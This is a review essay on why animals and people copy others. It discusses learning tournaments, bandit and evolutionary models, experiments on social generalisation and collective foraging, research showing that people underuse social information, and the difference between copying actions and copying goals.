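| 10 | 2.93 | 5% |

A newborn agent can expect a 50% higher payoff from copying a demonstrator that knows two behaviours than from innovating. Two behaviours are enough for the filter to work, and Rendell concludes that it may explain why copying is so common among animals. The copier does not have to judge anyone's success. Copying was beneficial even when an Observe move revealed nothing about the payoff, because the demonstrator's choice was already evidence that the behaviour was good.

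*Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* (Nakayama, Hisakado and Mori, 2017) makes the condition for copying explicit in a smaller model. The model is a bandit with one good arm, which occasionally turns bad while another becomes good. An agent that does not know the good arm either searches at random, succeeding with probability q_I, or copies, succeeding with probability q_O as long as somebody in the group knows the arm. The two methods cost the same. If q_O is no higher than q_I, searching is always better.

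Nakayama and colleagues give the example of a group of ten with q_I = 0.3 and q_O = 0.8. By their formulas, an agent that always searches knows the good arm about 60 per cent of the time. A single copier among nine searchers knows it about 74 per cent of the time, but nine copiers with one searcher each know it only about 47 per cent of the time. Copying therefore shows the same frequency dependence as in Rogers's model, even though it is no cheaper than searching. Agents who mix the two methods at the equilibrium rate do better than pure searchers as long as q_I is below about 0.7. This limit is lower than 0.8 because copying fails when nobody in the group knows the good arm.

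### Errors and a changing environment

Raising the frequency or size of copying errors made almost no difference to the ranking of the finalists, although the organisers had expected errors to be a weakness of copying. The rate of environmental change mattered slightly more. All ten finalists learned more when payoffs changed faster, though the best ones limited their learning so that they could keep earning. The runner-up overtook *discountmachine* in more stable environments, and also when a single Observe move showed the behaviour of many agents, which gave social learners more information per move.

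Some errors helped, because an agent that miscopied might acquire a behaviour that nobody else was performing. When the organisers removed this kind of error, *discountmachine* and the runner-up kept their places, since other strategies in the population were still innovating. But populations made up only of pure copiers could no longer maintain high payoffs. A follow-up paper, *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2011), reported that without these errors, populations that relied more on social learning had lower average fitness (r = −0.30). With the errors, the correlation among the finalists had been weakly positive.

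The strategies that did best in competition also tended to have the lowest average payoffs when everybody used them. Heavy copiers displaced agents that innovated more and left the population poorer, much as in Rogers's paradox. Filtering explains why an individual should copy, but like cost avoidance, it does not ensure that the group gains.

The organisers later ran a second tournament with 51 entries, described in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024). Agents had a fourth move, Refine, which improved a behaviour they already knew, and copiers acquired the improved version. Every learning move again took one round, as did Refine, and entries that did more of their learning by copying again scored higher. A strategy of observing once and then exploiting for ever did worse than more discerning strategies when behaviour in the population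 was still unrefined, but it could invade a population of those strategies when behaviour was highly refined.

Blind copying had an advantage in these simulations because it wasted no rounds on further learning when almost any behaviour it could copy was already excellent. In real life it may also save mental effort, but that was not the source of its advantage here.

### Learning that has to be rebuilt

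In the tournament, a behaviour passes whole from one agent to another. Critics of such models object that learners have to reconstruct a behaviour from what they see and what they already know. *A neural network model for the evolution of reconstructive social learning* (Chisausky, Daras and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that includes this step.

The model simulates 1,000 individuals that choose food by a cue such as colour. Each has a ten-node neural network that predicts a food item's quality from its cue. Offspring inherit the network with occasional mutations, and learning adjusts its last four connections. After each lesson, these connections change in proportion to the gap between the predicted quality and a target value. Individuals live for 500 time steps, learning at the start and foraging for the rest. Learning takes time from foraging but has no other penalty, and bad food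 does no harm during it. The cue that marks the best food shifts by a small, medium or large amount every 1, 10 or 100 generations.

Chisausky and colleagues compare three main ways of learning, each of which starts with ten items on offer:

| | Who picks the item? | What is the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-guided individual learning | The learner, by its own prediction | The item's true quality |
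| Socially guided learning | A demonstrator from the previous generation | The item's true quality |
| Socially instructed learning | A demonstrator from the previous generation | The quality the demonstrator predicts |

A socially guided learner is like an animal that notices what others are eating and then tastes it. A socially instructed learner is more like one being taught, because others tell it how good the food is and it never checks.

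Socially guided learning evolved in many environments that changed at an intermediate rate, nearly always in combination with individual learning. In very stable environments, the inherited network evolved the right preferences and learning disappeared, while in the least stable ones most populations relied on individual learning alone. A socially guided lesson took as long as an individual one and involved the same tasting, so its only advantage was the demonstrator's advice about where to look. Chisausky and colleagues conclude that social learning can evolve "purely by virtue of the information it provides".

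Socially instructed learning did not evolve in any of the nine environments when the two kinds of lesson came in random order. Chisausky and colleagues then gave instructed learners ten lessons in the time of one. Instructed learning still did not evolve, and populations seemed even more likely to lose learning altogether, possibly because the untrained networks at the start of a simulation made poor teachers. Letting learners favour successful demonstrators did not make instructed learning evolve either.

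The order of instruction and individual learning made the difference. When Chisausky and colleagues allowed the schedule to evolve, many populations came to put instruction first and individual learning after it, with about a quarter of the learning period spent on instruction. This schedule evolved even without the extra speed or the preference for successful demonstrators, though it evolved more often with both. Instruction directs a novice to the part of the range where good food probably is, and tasting then corrects any outdated information, which can't happen if instruction comes last. These learners resemble critical social learners, except that they go on to individual learning whether or not the copied information proves unsatisfactory.

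Chisausky and colleagues also ran a simulation in which no individual could save time by skipping instruction, because they fixed the learning period at 25 steps and the share of instruction at a quarter. When instruction came last or at random, the populations tended to evolve a social learning rate of zero, which meant that instruction no longer changed their networks. Ignoring it saved no time, so this rate must have evolved because the information was harmful.

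Even under the successful schedule, populations that combined instruction with individual learning performed only marginally better than purely individual learners, and they spent about as long learning or slightly longer. The task was simple enough that everyone ended up knowing much the same things, which left little to gain from a good teacher. The model shows that social learning can help even when it saves no time, but it gives little indication of how large the benefit might be for harder skills.

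### Cheaper learning or better information

The two explanations overlap more than they seem to. In the exponential example, a demonstrator that knows five behaviours has spent five rounds finding them, and a copier gets the best of them in one. We can correctly describe the copier as getting a payoff of 2.28 from one round or as saving four rounds of searching. Filtering improves the behaviour that copiers learn in each round, so they need fewer rounds to reach any given standard.

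Le (2026), in *The forces at hand*, also describes social learning as saving costs, but in a different kind of model. Individuals have 20 traits, each either fixed by inheritance or left open for learning, and learners repeatedly guess all their open traits at once until every guess is right. Only an exact match brings any benefit, and fitness is higher when it takes fewer attempts. Social cues make each guess more accurate. With ten open traits, an unaided learner succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. Cues that raise the accuracy of each guess from 50 to 82 per cent increase this to about once in seven.

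Le shows that these cues affect selection for staying open to learning only by lowering its cost, while the benefit comes entirely from environmental change. In a static environment, selection went against openness in all 132 simulations, however strong the cues. But Le's learners can use better information only to finish sooner, because there is no second-best answer to improve on, and Le acknowledges that the result may depend on this feature. Agents in the bandit model can use the same advantage to find a better behaviour.

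Resource-rational analysis can accommodate either description, since a strategy can do better by raising expected utility or by lowering expected cost. That breadth weakens the analogy with the cost-avoidance argument in three ways.

In Taylor-Davies's analogy, a learner accepts noisier information in return for a saving. The tournament has no such trade-off. Observe is noisier than Innovate, but it usually finds something worth more, and both take one turn. An agent that copies therefore gives up nothing of value, and ordinary expected utility theory is enough to recommend copying.

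In these simulations, the benefit of copying doesn't depend on limited minds either. Thinking carries no penalty for agents in the tournament, and Chisausky and colleagues assume that the networks' calculations take no time. An agent with unlimited reasoning ability would still have only about 50 rounds to learn about 100 behaviours, and would still gain by watching others. If saving thought were the main reason to copy, copying should become rarer as thinking becomes easier, and neither set of simulations gives any reason to expect that.

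The explanations also lead to different predictions about when copying should stop. If copying helps by avoiding the costs of individual learning, lowering those costs should reduce copying. If it helps by filtering, it should fail when demonstrators know only one behaviour, act at random or want different things from the learner, however costly it is to learn alone. The organisers' simulations without filtering support the second prediction, as does the failure of instruction at ten times the speed. People's copying in laboratory bandit tasks is harder to interpret, because a good demonstrator can both point to a better option and shorten the search for it.

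## A bandit experiment in which copying replaces exploration

In the tournament, every agent earned the same payoff from the same behaviour, so a copier could use a good behaviour unchanged. But people often learn from others whose tastes, skills or circumstances differ from their own, as when they choose a restaurant from strangers' reviews. Witt and colleagues designed a bandit task for this situation. They also estimated how much the same people explored with and without others to watch, which is directly relevant to whether copying replaces exploration.

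### The task

A player sees a grid of 121 tiles, one of them already revealed, and has 14 choices in which to collect as much reward as possible. A tile gives almost the same reward every time, and players can return to it as often as they like. Neighbouring tiles have similar rewards, so the tiles near a good one are probably good too.

Four people play at once, each on a different grid. Witt and colleagues generated the four grids from a common parent and kept only sets in which every pair of grids had a correlation of about 0.6. The rich areas are therefore in roughly the same place for everyone, but the players' best tiles usually differ. In the cover story, four scientists collect different salts from alien oceans, so they don't compete. In group rounds, players see what all three teammates chose and earned without using up a turn, so social learning here takes only attention.

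### From one reward to the next choice

Witt and colleagues call their own model of the players Social Generalization. It builds on an existing model of solitary search, which begins by estimating what each untried tile would pay. The method is Gaussian process regression, which gives a best estimate for every tile and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. The influence of a known tile on another tile at distance d is

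k = exp(−d² / 2λ²)

where λ sets how far the player generalises. The grids have a true λ of 2, which makes k 0.88 for the next tile, 0.61 two tiles away and 0.14 four tiles away. Suppose a player finds a tile that pays 1 unit more than average. The estimate for the next tile rises to 0.88 above average, and the uncertainty there falls from 1 to 0.47. Four tiles away, both have hardly changed.

The model then adds a bonus for uncertainty:

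value = estimated reward + β × uncertainty

A player with a high β favors unknown tiles, while a player with a β near zero favors the best tile found so far. In the example, the known tile has a value of 1 and the next one has a value of 0.88 + 0.47β, so the player moves on only if β is above about 0.25. Witt and colleagues call this directed exploration, because the player goes where there is most to learn. The last parameter, τ, sets how random the choices are.

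Social Generalization puts teammates' results into the same calculation as the player's own but adds an extra noise term, ε, to each of them. If ε were 0, the player would trust a teammate's reward as much as a personal one. Otherwise, a single result from a teammate moves the estimate for that tile only a fraction 1/(1 + ε) of the way from the average to the observed reward. If ε is 3.2, a teammate's reward of 1 unit above average raises the player's estimate by 0.24 for the same tile and by 0.21 for the next one, so the player learns about that part of the grid without using a choice on it.

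Witt and colleagues compared this model, Social Generalization, with three others. In the asocial model, players ignore their teammates. In Decision Biasing, a player becomes more likely to choose whatever tiles teammates have just chosen, whether or not those tiles gave a high reward. In Value Shaping, a teammate's reward raises or lowers the value a player assigns to the tile the teammate chose, but not to the tiles around it. Only Social Generalization therefore predicts that a player who sees a teammate succeed will often try a neighboring tile.

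### Which model wins in simulations

To find the best strategy for the task, Witt and colleagues simulated evolution in populations of 100 agents. Agents played in groups of four, and the highest scorer in each group left a copy in the next generation, occasionally with a changed parameter or a different model. After 500 generations, every starting mixture had become a population of Social Generalization agents, even those that had started with none. In further simulations, Social Generalization took over whenever the correlation between grids was 0.2 or more. When the learner shared a grid with an expert, Social Generalization tied with Value Shaping.

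Unlike Rogers's copiers, Social Generalization agents can take over the whole population, because each one keeps collecting rewards and information on its own grid. The simulations also don't penalize computation, so they select for reward alone.

The evolved agents had an average ε of about 3.2. *Social learning with a grain of salt* (Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the work, put it at 3.29, which the 2024 article uses as its benchmark for people. Both values mean that the best agents used their teammates' results but trusted them much less than their own. Their β was only 0.19.

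### What people did

For the first experiment, Witt and colleagues recruited 188 people online and analysed the 128 whose groups stayed complete. It had eight rounds, all played in groups. Players searched closer to a teammate who had just earned a high reward. As that reward rose, they became more likely to choose the teammate's tile, and the chance of choosing an adjacent tile rose about twice as fast, as Social Generalization predicts.

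The second experiment, with 132 people, alternated eight group rounds with eight solo rounds, in which players could not see their teammates. Players earned more in group rounds, by about half a standard deviation. Part of the first result came from the grids themselves. Because the four players' grids had rich areas in similar places, players ended up closer to teammates who had found high rewards even in solo rounds. The slope of this relationship was −4.29 in solo rounds and −5.44 in group rounds. About four fifths of the apparent attraction to successful teammates would therefore have occurred without any social learning, although the remainder was statistically reliable.

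In another version, 156 people played with grids with a correlation of only 0.1. The instructions were the same, but the asocial model now described most people best, so players were evidently not just doing what they thought the instructions called for.

Witt and colleagues tested each model by fitting it to seven of a player's rounds and predicting the eighth. The table gives the average prediction error in the experiments with a correlation of 0.6. Lower errors are better, and random guessing would score about 530.

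| Model | First experiment | Second experiment, group rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Asocial | 448.1 | 369.4 |
| Decision Biasing | 357.2 | 367.2 |
| Value Shaping | 379.5 | 378.8 |
| Social Generalization | 356.9 | 365.5 |

Social Generalization has the lowest error in both columns, but its lead over Decision Biasing is tiny. Witt and colleagues report a probability of 0.98 in the first experiment and 0.94 in the second that Social Generalization is the best model for more people in the population than any other model. These probabilities are compatible with a narrow lead and many exceptions. Social Generalization best described 110 of the 260 people in the two experiments, so the parameters below describe a minority of the players.

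| | Evolved agents | First experiment | Second experiment, group rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation, λ | 1.96 | 1.11 | 1.1 |
| Directed exploration, β | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Randomness, τ | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Social noise, ε | 3.2 | 12.55 | 9.5 |
| Weight of a single result from a teammate, 1/(1 + ε) | 24% | 7% | 10% |

People generalised less widely than the evolved agents and gave their teammates' results less than half the weight.

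### Does copying replace exploration?

The main evidence that copying replaces exploration is that the same people had a lower β in group rounds than in solo rounds (p = 0.004). Witt and colleagues had registered this prediction before collecting the data. The effect was modest (standardised size 0.23). Players who relied more on their teammates also had a lower β, with a rank correlation between β and ε of 0.29 in the first experiment and 0.34 in the second.

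The correlation is the weaker of the two findings. It compares different people and relates two parameters estimated from the same choices. When Witt and colleagues simulated players with known parameters and then estimated those parameters from the simulated choices, the estimates of ε had a rank correlation of only 0.51 with the true values, compared with 0.85 for β.

The drop in β is more convincing, but it has at least two possible explanations. Teammates' results may supply information that players would otherwise have to collect themselves, leaving less reason to explore. In that case, social learning would be replacing exploration. But further simulations showed that a lower β would also have earned players more in solo rounds. People seem to explore too much when they are alone, and having teammates may correct this. Witt and colleagues suggest, for example, that seeing a teammate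 settle on a good tile may prompt others to settle too, in which case the teammate's example matters more than the information. The low β of the evolved agents doesn't help distinguish between these explanations, since a low β is best with or without teammates.

The experiments don't show that copying saves thought either. Witt and colleagues infer that directed exploration is mentally demanding from earlier studies, in which people did less of it when they had to keep something else in mind or choose under time pressure. Social learning would then let people "offload these costs of directed exploration". But neither of the two main experiments varied mental load or measured effort, and every round had 14 choices whether or not there were teammates to watch.

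If the model were a literal description of the mind, a group player would do more computation than a solo player. By the last choice of a round, a solo player has seen 14 results and a group player has seen 56. The standard calculation for Gaussian process regression grows with the cube of the number of results, so it takes 64 times as much work in the group. People presumably use an approximation that takes much less work, but they still have four grids to look at instead of one. Copying saves effort only if watching the other three players takes less thought than deciding where to explore, and nobody has compared the two in this task.

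The experiments do support the claim that social learning reduces the reward lost to exploration. A player who tries an unknown tile gives up the reward of a known good one, and players with teammates did this less often and earned more. This saving is resource-rational only in the wide sense.

### Copying where it cannot help

A different kind of task gives some idea of what people do when social information is useless. In *Adaptive mechanisms of social and asocial learning in immersive collective foraging*, Wu, Deffner and colleagues (2025) had 128 people search for rewards in the video game Minecraft, alone or in groups of four. Each field held 400 pumpkins or watermelons, a quarter of which contained a reward. Breaking one open took 2.25 seconds, and a round lasted two minutes. When someone found a reward, a blue splash appeared that others could see if they were facing that way.

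In "smooth" rounds the rewards were clustered, so a splash meant more rewards were probably nearby. In "random" rounds they were scattered, and a splash gave no information about the blocks around it. Players knew which kind of round they were in. Unlike the alien scientists, they competed for the same rewards and could not look for blocks and watch each other at the same time. In smooth group rounds, having more players in view predicted fewer rewards one to two seconds later, so watching had a measurable downside. After adjusting for how fast groups used up the field, Wu and colleagues found no reliable difference in success between groups and individuals.

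They then modelled each choice of the next block as a weighted combination of the block's distance, visibility, predicted reward and closeness to other players. The weight on closeness to players who had just found a reward was 1.0 in smooth rounds. This weight grew the longer a player had gone without a reward, so the best model resembled the conditional social learner described by Enquist and colleagues, which tries learning alone first and copies if that fails. Players were not reliably drawn towards unsuccessful players.

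In random rounds, the weight on successful players was 0.29 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.53), so people were still somewhat drawn to successful players when copying could not help. Otherwise, they avoided each other in these rounds, keeping further apart and following others less often than expected by chance.

Wu and colleagues offer three explanations for the remaining attraction. Copying successful people may be a habit that is hard to drop because it is often useful. Players may have seen patterns in the random fields, as gamblers do in runs of luck. Or copying may be a "computationally cheap tool" for exploring, because heading for someone else is an easy way to pick a new place to search.

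Only the last explanation would support resource rationality in the narrow sense, but it fits the data less well than the other two. If a player only needs somewhere else to go, an unsuccessful player's location should serve as well as a successful one's, yet only successful players reliably attracted others. The splash may have mattered just because it was easy to notice. Random rounds are also a weak test of any explanation, since every untouched block was equally likely to hold a reward and following somebody took little effort beyond the walk.

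Wu and colleagues propose a stricter test with anti-correlated rewards, where success in one place would mean failure nearby. People who still followed successful players would lose rewards. Their copying would show how persistent the tendency is, but it could come from either habit or a way of saving thought. A more specific test would add a memory task to some rounds and leave the rewards unchanged. If copying is a way to explore with less thought, people should copy more during the memory task, including in random rounds. Asking players where they expected the next reward would show whether they had imagined a pattern.

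### People copy less than the models recommend

The main objection to this argument is that people in experiments tend to make too little use of others, although they should copy often if copying saves effort and brings rewards. Players in Witt and colleagues' first experiment had an average ε of 12.55, nearly four times the optimal value, and those who relied more on their teammates earned more. The comparison is a little unfair, because the optimal ε evolved in agents that also generalised more widely and chose less randomly than people do. Still, the relationship with earnings suggests that most players would have gained from copying more.

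The pattern is much more general. Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021), in *Social information use and social information waste*, reviewed experiments with adults on five types of task and found 45 studies in which people underused social information and four in which they overused it. Their usual standard is that two people's opinions deserve equal weight if there is no reason to think one is better informed than the other.

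Most of this evidence comes from advice-taking experiments, in which a participant estimates something like the height of Mount Everest, sees another person's estimate and may then revise their own. The best policy is usually to move halfway towards the other person's estimate. Morin and colleagues list 40 such experiments from 17 publications, and in all of them people moved less than halfway in at least one condition.

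Bandit tasks gave similar results, with six clear cases of people underusing social information and one of overuse. In one of these experiments, 20 of 55 participants never looked at free information about other people's choices that would have helped them. In another type of task, participants designed virtual arrowheads and earned points based on how well these hunted. They made good use of other people's designs when these were free to see. When they had to choose between feedback on their own arrowhead and a look at someone else's, they tended to choose the feedback, although looking at someone else's design earned more points.

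Morin and colleagues also cite experiments in which access to social information made people explore more, which seems to contradict the idea that copying replaces exploration. But "exploration" may mean different things in these studies. In an arrowhead experiment, copying a very different design counts as exploration because it is a large change, whereas β measures only a player's attraction to uncertain options. Copying could therefore increase exploration as measured in the arrowhead experiment while lowering β.

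### Why people might copy too little

Witt and colleagues suggest that underuse may itself be resource-rational. Working out exactly how much to discount a teammate's result is complicated, so it may be simpler to rely on one's own information and look at others' only when that fails. This is possible, but the article then uses the effort of thinking to explain both why people copy and why they don't copy more. Unless the thought each activity takes is measured, the idea could fit almost any amount of copying.

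In *The neural underpinnings of an optimal exploitation of social information under uncertainty*, 29 players judged a location on a circle by combining two pieces of information. When both came from other people, one of whom was more accurate, players weighted them almost optimally. When one piece was their own, most players gave too little weight to the other person's. This small experiment counts against the idea that people underweight social information because weighing unreliable information is difficult, since that difficulty should have appeared in both cases.

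Several other explanations are available, and Morin and colleagues find problems with all of them:

- Western individualism can't be the whole story, because underuse also occurs in Japan and China, among pastoralists, and in a group of executives from 24 countries.
- People know the reasons for their own opinions but not for other people's. Yet they also give too much weight to someone else's estimate when an experimenter falsely presents it as theirs.
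- People may be on guard against manipulation, but in most of these experiments nobody is trying to persuade them of anything. They simply see what another participant answered.
- People may avoid copying because too many others copy, as in Rogers's model. In these experiments most people copy too little, so such a fear would be mistaken.

Learning by oneself may also be more engaging, since the participant acts and sees what happens. Morin and colleagues doubt that this is a sufficient explanation, because people also underuse social information in tasks where they receive all their information passively.

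People may also see social information as riskier than information they gather themselves. Cruz y Celis Peniche (2026), in *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information*, tested this with 240 British adults in an online "Farming Game". Participants learned about the yields of two crops over 20 trials. One group chose crops and saw the results, another chose which of two anonymous farmers to watch, and a third did the same but also saw signs of each farmer's wealth, from a basket to an industrial harvester. All three groups saw the same set of yields.

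Participants then picked the crop they thought better and made 20 choices between that crop, whose yield varied, and a new one with a guaranteed yield. Anyone who distrusted what they had learned from others should have chosen the guaranteed crop more often. Compared with participants who had learned for themselves, those who had watched farmers chose the variable crop about equally often (a difference of −0.05 in log-odds, 95 per cent interval −0.50 to 0.41), and those who had also seen signs of wealth chose it slightly more often (0.24, −0.18 to 0.69).

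The intervals are wide, and the one for the first comparison runs from odds of gambling about 40 per cent lower to odds about 50 per cent higher. The test also assumed that people who feel sure of what they have learned will gamble more on it. But participants who reported greater certainty took no more risks, so gambling may be a poor measure of trust. Cruz y Celis Peniche acknowledges that the anonymous farmers may have been too minimal a form of social information to produce an effect.

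Cruz y Celis Peniche thinks entertainment is a more likely cause. In many earlier experiments, only the people learning alone got to play, whereas the Farming Game gave everybody something to do. But the game assigned people to one way of learning instead of letting them choose, so it could not show whether people still neglect social information when both ways are equally entertaining.

All these explanations are hard to reconcile with a simple cost-avoidance argument. Other people's answers were often free in these studies, while learning alone still had its usual costs. Either people place some value on finding things out for themselves, or they bring to the laboratory a level of trust they acquired elsewhere.

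### Learning how much to copy

The models discussed so far mostly treat the tendency to copy as something a learner inherits or a fixed feature of a player. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, propose that people learn it from rewards in the same way that they learn everything else. In their model, a person deciding whether to hunt rabbits considers several features of the option and adds up their weighted values:

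value of hunting rabbits = (size of the rabbit × its weight) + (share of others hunting rabbits × its weight)

After the hunt, both weights change in proportion to the difference between the reward and what the person expected. If following the majority has usually led to rewards, the weight on other people's choices becomes positive, and the person will tend to follow majorities in new situations too. If the majority has usually been wrong, the weight becomes negative. The same process can therefore lead people to copy the majority or to copy the successful, depending on which feature has predicted rewards.

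Schultner and colleagues tested this in six experiments with 1,941 people. In the first (285 people), participants repeatedly chose between two colours while seeing what others had chosen. For half the participants, the majority's colour usually paid, and for the other half, the minority's did. They then faced two new colours. On the first trial, before they could have learned anything about them, 92 per cent of the first group followed the majority, compared with 30 per cent of the second.

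The same thing happened when participants saw other people's payoffs instead of their choices, and when there were four options instead of two. In another experiment, participants saw both choices and payoffs, only one of which predicted their own rewards, and they later favoured whichever had been useful. The effect also carried over to a different task. People who had done well by following the majority moved a median of 36 per cent of the way towards another person's estimate of how many items were on a screen, compared with 27 per cent for those who had done badly by it.

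The last experiment, with 309 people, tested whether social and non-social learning share a mechanism. If they do, people who see two cues that predict the same reward should attribute only part of it to each. Participants learned about some colours alone and about others while also seeing what other people chose. They later preferred a high-paying colour they had learned about alone to an equally good one they had learned about while seeing other people's choices. This suggests that they had attributed some of the reward to those choices.

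Sharing credit could also help explain why people underuse social information, although Schultner and colleagues did not test this. Someone whose own observations usually predict rewards well would learn to give other people's choices little weight, even if those choices were also informative, and might keep doing so in an experiment where they deserve more. Some Minecraft players may have headed for uninformative splashes because, in their past experience, successful people were usually worth following.

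The participants arrived with preferences. After equally strong lessons in favour of the majority or the minority, 92 per cent followed the majority but only 70 per cent followed the minority, and Schultner and colleagues allow for an initial leaning towards the majority in their model. The experiments can't show whether that leaning comes from evolution or from earlier experience.

A learned tendency to copy is compatible with Lieder and Griffiths's theory, which allows for lifelong learning. Here, however, participants learned from money and points, and the learning rule has no term for effort, so such learners would not copy more just because it was easier than thinking. Unlike snerdwumps, they can come to copy less within a lifetime when copying stops being rewarded. In Schultner and colleagues' simulations, the weight on other people's choices fell once those choices no longer predicted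 rewards well.

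## Copying actions or learning how things work

Most of the models discussed so far treat copying as one activity with one cost, which is often zero. But someone watching another person can learn different things, such as the movements, the purpose behind them or the reason they work. Wu, Vélez and Cushman (2022), in *Representational Exchange in Human Social Learning*, rank these ways of learning by how much computation they take and argue that the more demanding ones give the learner something more flexible. This is a resource-rational account in the narrow sense, because the cost it counts is that of thinking.

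### From actions to beliefs

In their example, a friend baking baguettes pours boiling water into a skillet on the bottom rack as the loaves go into the oven. An observer can imitate this next time. Imitation may improve the observer's baguettes at once, but an imitator may also pour the water when baking soft bread, where it does no good. A more thoughtful observer might work out that the water makes steam, which makes the crust crunchy. This observer can spray water on the loaves instead, or leave out the step for soft bread.

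Uchiyama, Tennie and Wu (2023), in *Model-Based Assimilation Transmits and Recombines World Models*, give a formula for each level of this range. In these formulas, ∝ means "is proportional to".

| Method | What the learner acquires | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Action copying | The action A | P(own A) ∝ P(other's A) |
| Value inference | The value V that the other person places on an outcome | P(V given A) ∝ P(A given V) × P(V) |
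| Model-based inference | The other person's beliefs B about how the world works, and what that person finds rewarding, R | P(B, R given A) ∝ P(A given B, R) × P(B, R) |

Both kinds of inference use Bayes' rule, which multiplies how likely the action would be under each guess by how plausible that guess was beforehand. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas pointed out that inferring goals therefore takes a separate calculation for every guess. Inferring beliefs as well as goals multiplies the number of guesses. With ten possible goals and ten possible sets of beliefs, an observer has 100 combinations to check, while someone who just copies the action doesn't need to do these calculations.

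In return, the learner gains knowledge that applies in more situations. Knowing the demonstrator's goal helps when the old way of reaching it fails, and knowing how the world works can even serve goals the demonstrator never had. On this account, people should copy the exact actions they see when they understand little and mistakes are serious, as when they operate an MRI scanner for the first time.

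Inferring someone's reasons only makes sense if the person has some. An experienced baker may pour the water out of habit, without knowing what it does. An observer who concludes that the baker has a theory about steam is then inventing that theory, though it may still be correct and useful.

The methods are ranked by how much calculation each requires of the learner, and nobody has measured the effort directly. Copying an action takes effort too. Uchiyama and colleagues point out that the learner has to translate another person's movements into their own, which can be hard when the movements are new. Even watching takes time and thought, as Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, a study of how people choose between observing others and exploring alone.

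### Why a changing environment favours copying goals

Roberts-Gaal and Cushman (2023), in *Computational principles underlying the evolution of cultural learning mechanisms*, ask when evolution would favour copying actions and when it would favour copying outcomes. They borrow a distinction from research on learning by reward. A model-free learner remembers which actions have been rewarded, while a model-based learner also represents what each action leads to and uses this to plan. In their version, a model-free social learner copies another person's action. A model-based social learner copies the outcome that the person achieved and works out which action will now produce it, which psychologists call emulation.

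The model has two actions and two outcomes, with fixed values β and −β. In each generation, a shock occurs with probability Δ and redraws at random which action leads to which outcome. With only individual learners, who incur a cost κ, and model-free copiers, who incur none, this is equivalent to Rogers's model with costless copying. Model-based copiers incur a cost λ and reproduce the demonstrator's outcome, good or bad, even if a shock has occurred since the demonstrator's generation.

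Roberts-Gaal and Cushman studied the competition between the three types by simulation, but a simple rule also follows from their assumptions. Let E be the share of the previous generation that achieved the good outcome minus the share that got the bad one. The average payoffs are then

individual learner: β − κ

model-free copier: βE(1 − Δ)

model-based copier: βE − λ

Copying the goal is therefore better than copying the action when βEΔ > λ, that is, when the expected loss from outdated actions exceeds the extra cost of model-based copying. The table shows the payoffs to the first copier among individual learners (E = 1) when β = 1, κ = 0.4 and λ = 0.3.

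| Chance of a shock, Δ | Individual learner | Model-free copier | Model-based copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The simulations had populations of 120. With κ at 0.4 and λ between 0.1 and 0.3, model-free copiers almost disappeared as shocks became more frequent, and model-based copiers became more common, especially when λ was low. Social learning should disappear at this κ once Δ reaches 0.4 if model-based copying isn't possible, but when it was possible, social learners remained common at every rate of change, even with λ at 0.3. Model-based copiers died out if λ was higher than κ. If both costs were extremely high, model-free copiers dominated however often the environment changed.

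Copying goals can also avoid Rogers's paradox. In a population of only individual learners and model-based copiers, everyone achieves the good outcome, so a model-based copier earns β − λ however many others are copying. If λ is below κ, mean fitness is higher than in a population of only individual learners. But even a few model-free copiers introduce mistakes, which model-based copiers then pass on, so the population still needs some individual learners to correct them.

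This result depends on the good outcome staying good. Roberts-Gaal and Cushman acknowledge that if shocks changed the value of the outcomes instead, their model-based copiers could not detect this.

They describe λ as the difficulty of fitting a model of the environment and of the other person's intentions, which sounds like a cost of thinking. But a model-based copier also has to find out which action currently produces the outcome, and in real life that may take trial and error. λ can therefore include the costs of both exploration and thought, like the single cost in McElreath and colleagues' model. The model also assumes that emulation costs more than imitation, so its results can't be evidence for that claim.

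### Passing on advice about bait and fish

Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025), in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, tested the prediction about changing environments with 1,093 people online. Participants played a 12-turn fishing game. On each turn they chose a bait, which caught one kind of fish nine times out of ten and another kind otherwise. One kind of fish was worth more, but participants had no reliable way to see this, and the market prices shown in the game gave no useful information about which bait to choose.

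The researchers divided the participants into 12 "microcultures", each with six generations of about 15 people. Every participant received a written message before playing and could edit it afterwards for the next generation. The first generation received messages recommending either the best bait or the best fish. From then on, the better a participant had done at choosing the right bait, the more likely the researchers were to pass on that participant's message. Participants did not know about this selection. In the six stable microcultures, each bait always caught the same fish. In the six variable ones, the pairing reversed with every generation, so the best bait for one generation was the worst for the next, although the best fish stayed the same.

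By the last generation, the messages contained the following:

| | Mention a bait | Mention a fish |
|---|---|---|
| Stable microcultures | 95.5% | 23.6% |
| Variable microcultures | 79.8% | 78.7% |

Across all generations, the odds that a message mentioned a fish were about 12 times higher in the variable microcultures (95 per cent interval 3.6 to 39.6). The odds that it mentioned a bait were about 70 per cent lower, as Roberts-Gaal and colleagues had predicted. Participants didn't know that anything changed between generations, so the difference must have come mainly from the selection of messages.

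The researchers had not expected so many messages in the variable microcultures to mention a bait. About two thirds of these messages explained which bait caught which fish, rather than simply recommending a bait. One participant wrote that a bait called Zigu "seems to consistently catch Addish fish in my experience." This was true for that participant but wrong for the next generation. The world stayed the same throughout each participant's game, so participants had no reason to think the information would go out of date.

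These explanations may have made the advice worse. The odds of choosing the right bait rose by about 8 per cent per generation in the stable microcultures (interval 1 to 17 per cent) and by an estimated 3 per cent in the variable ones, where the interval includes zero. But the two intervals overlap so much that the experiment provides little evidence that the trends differ.

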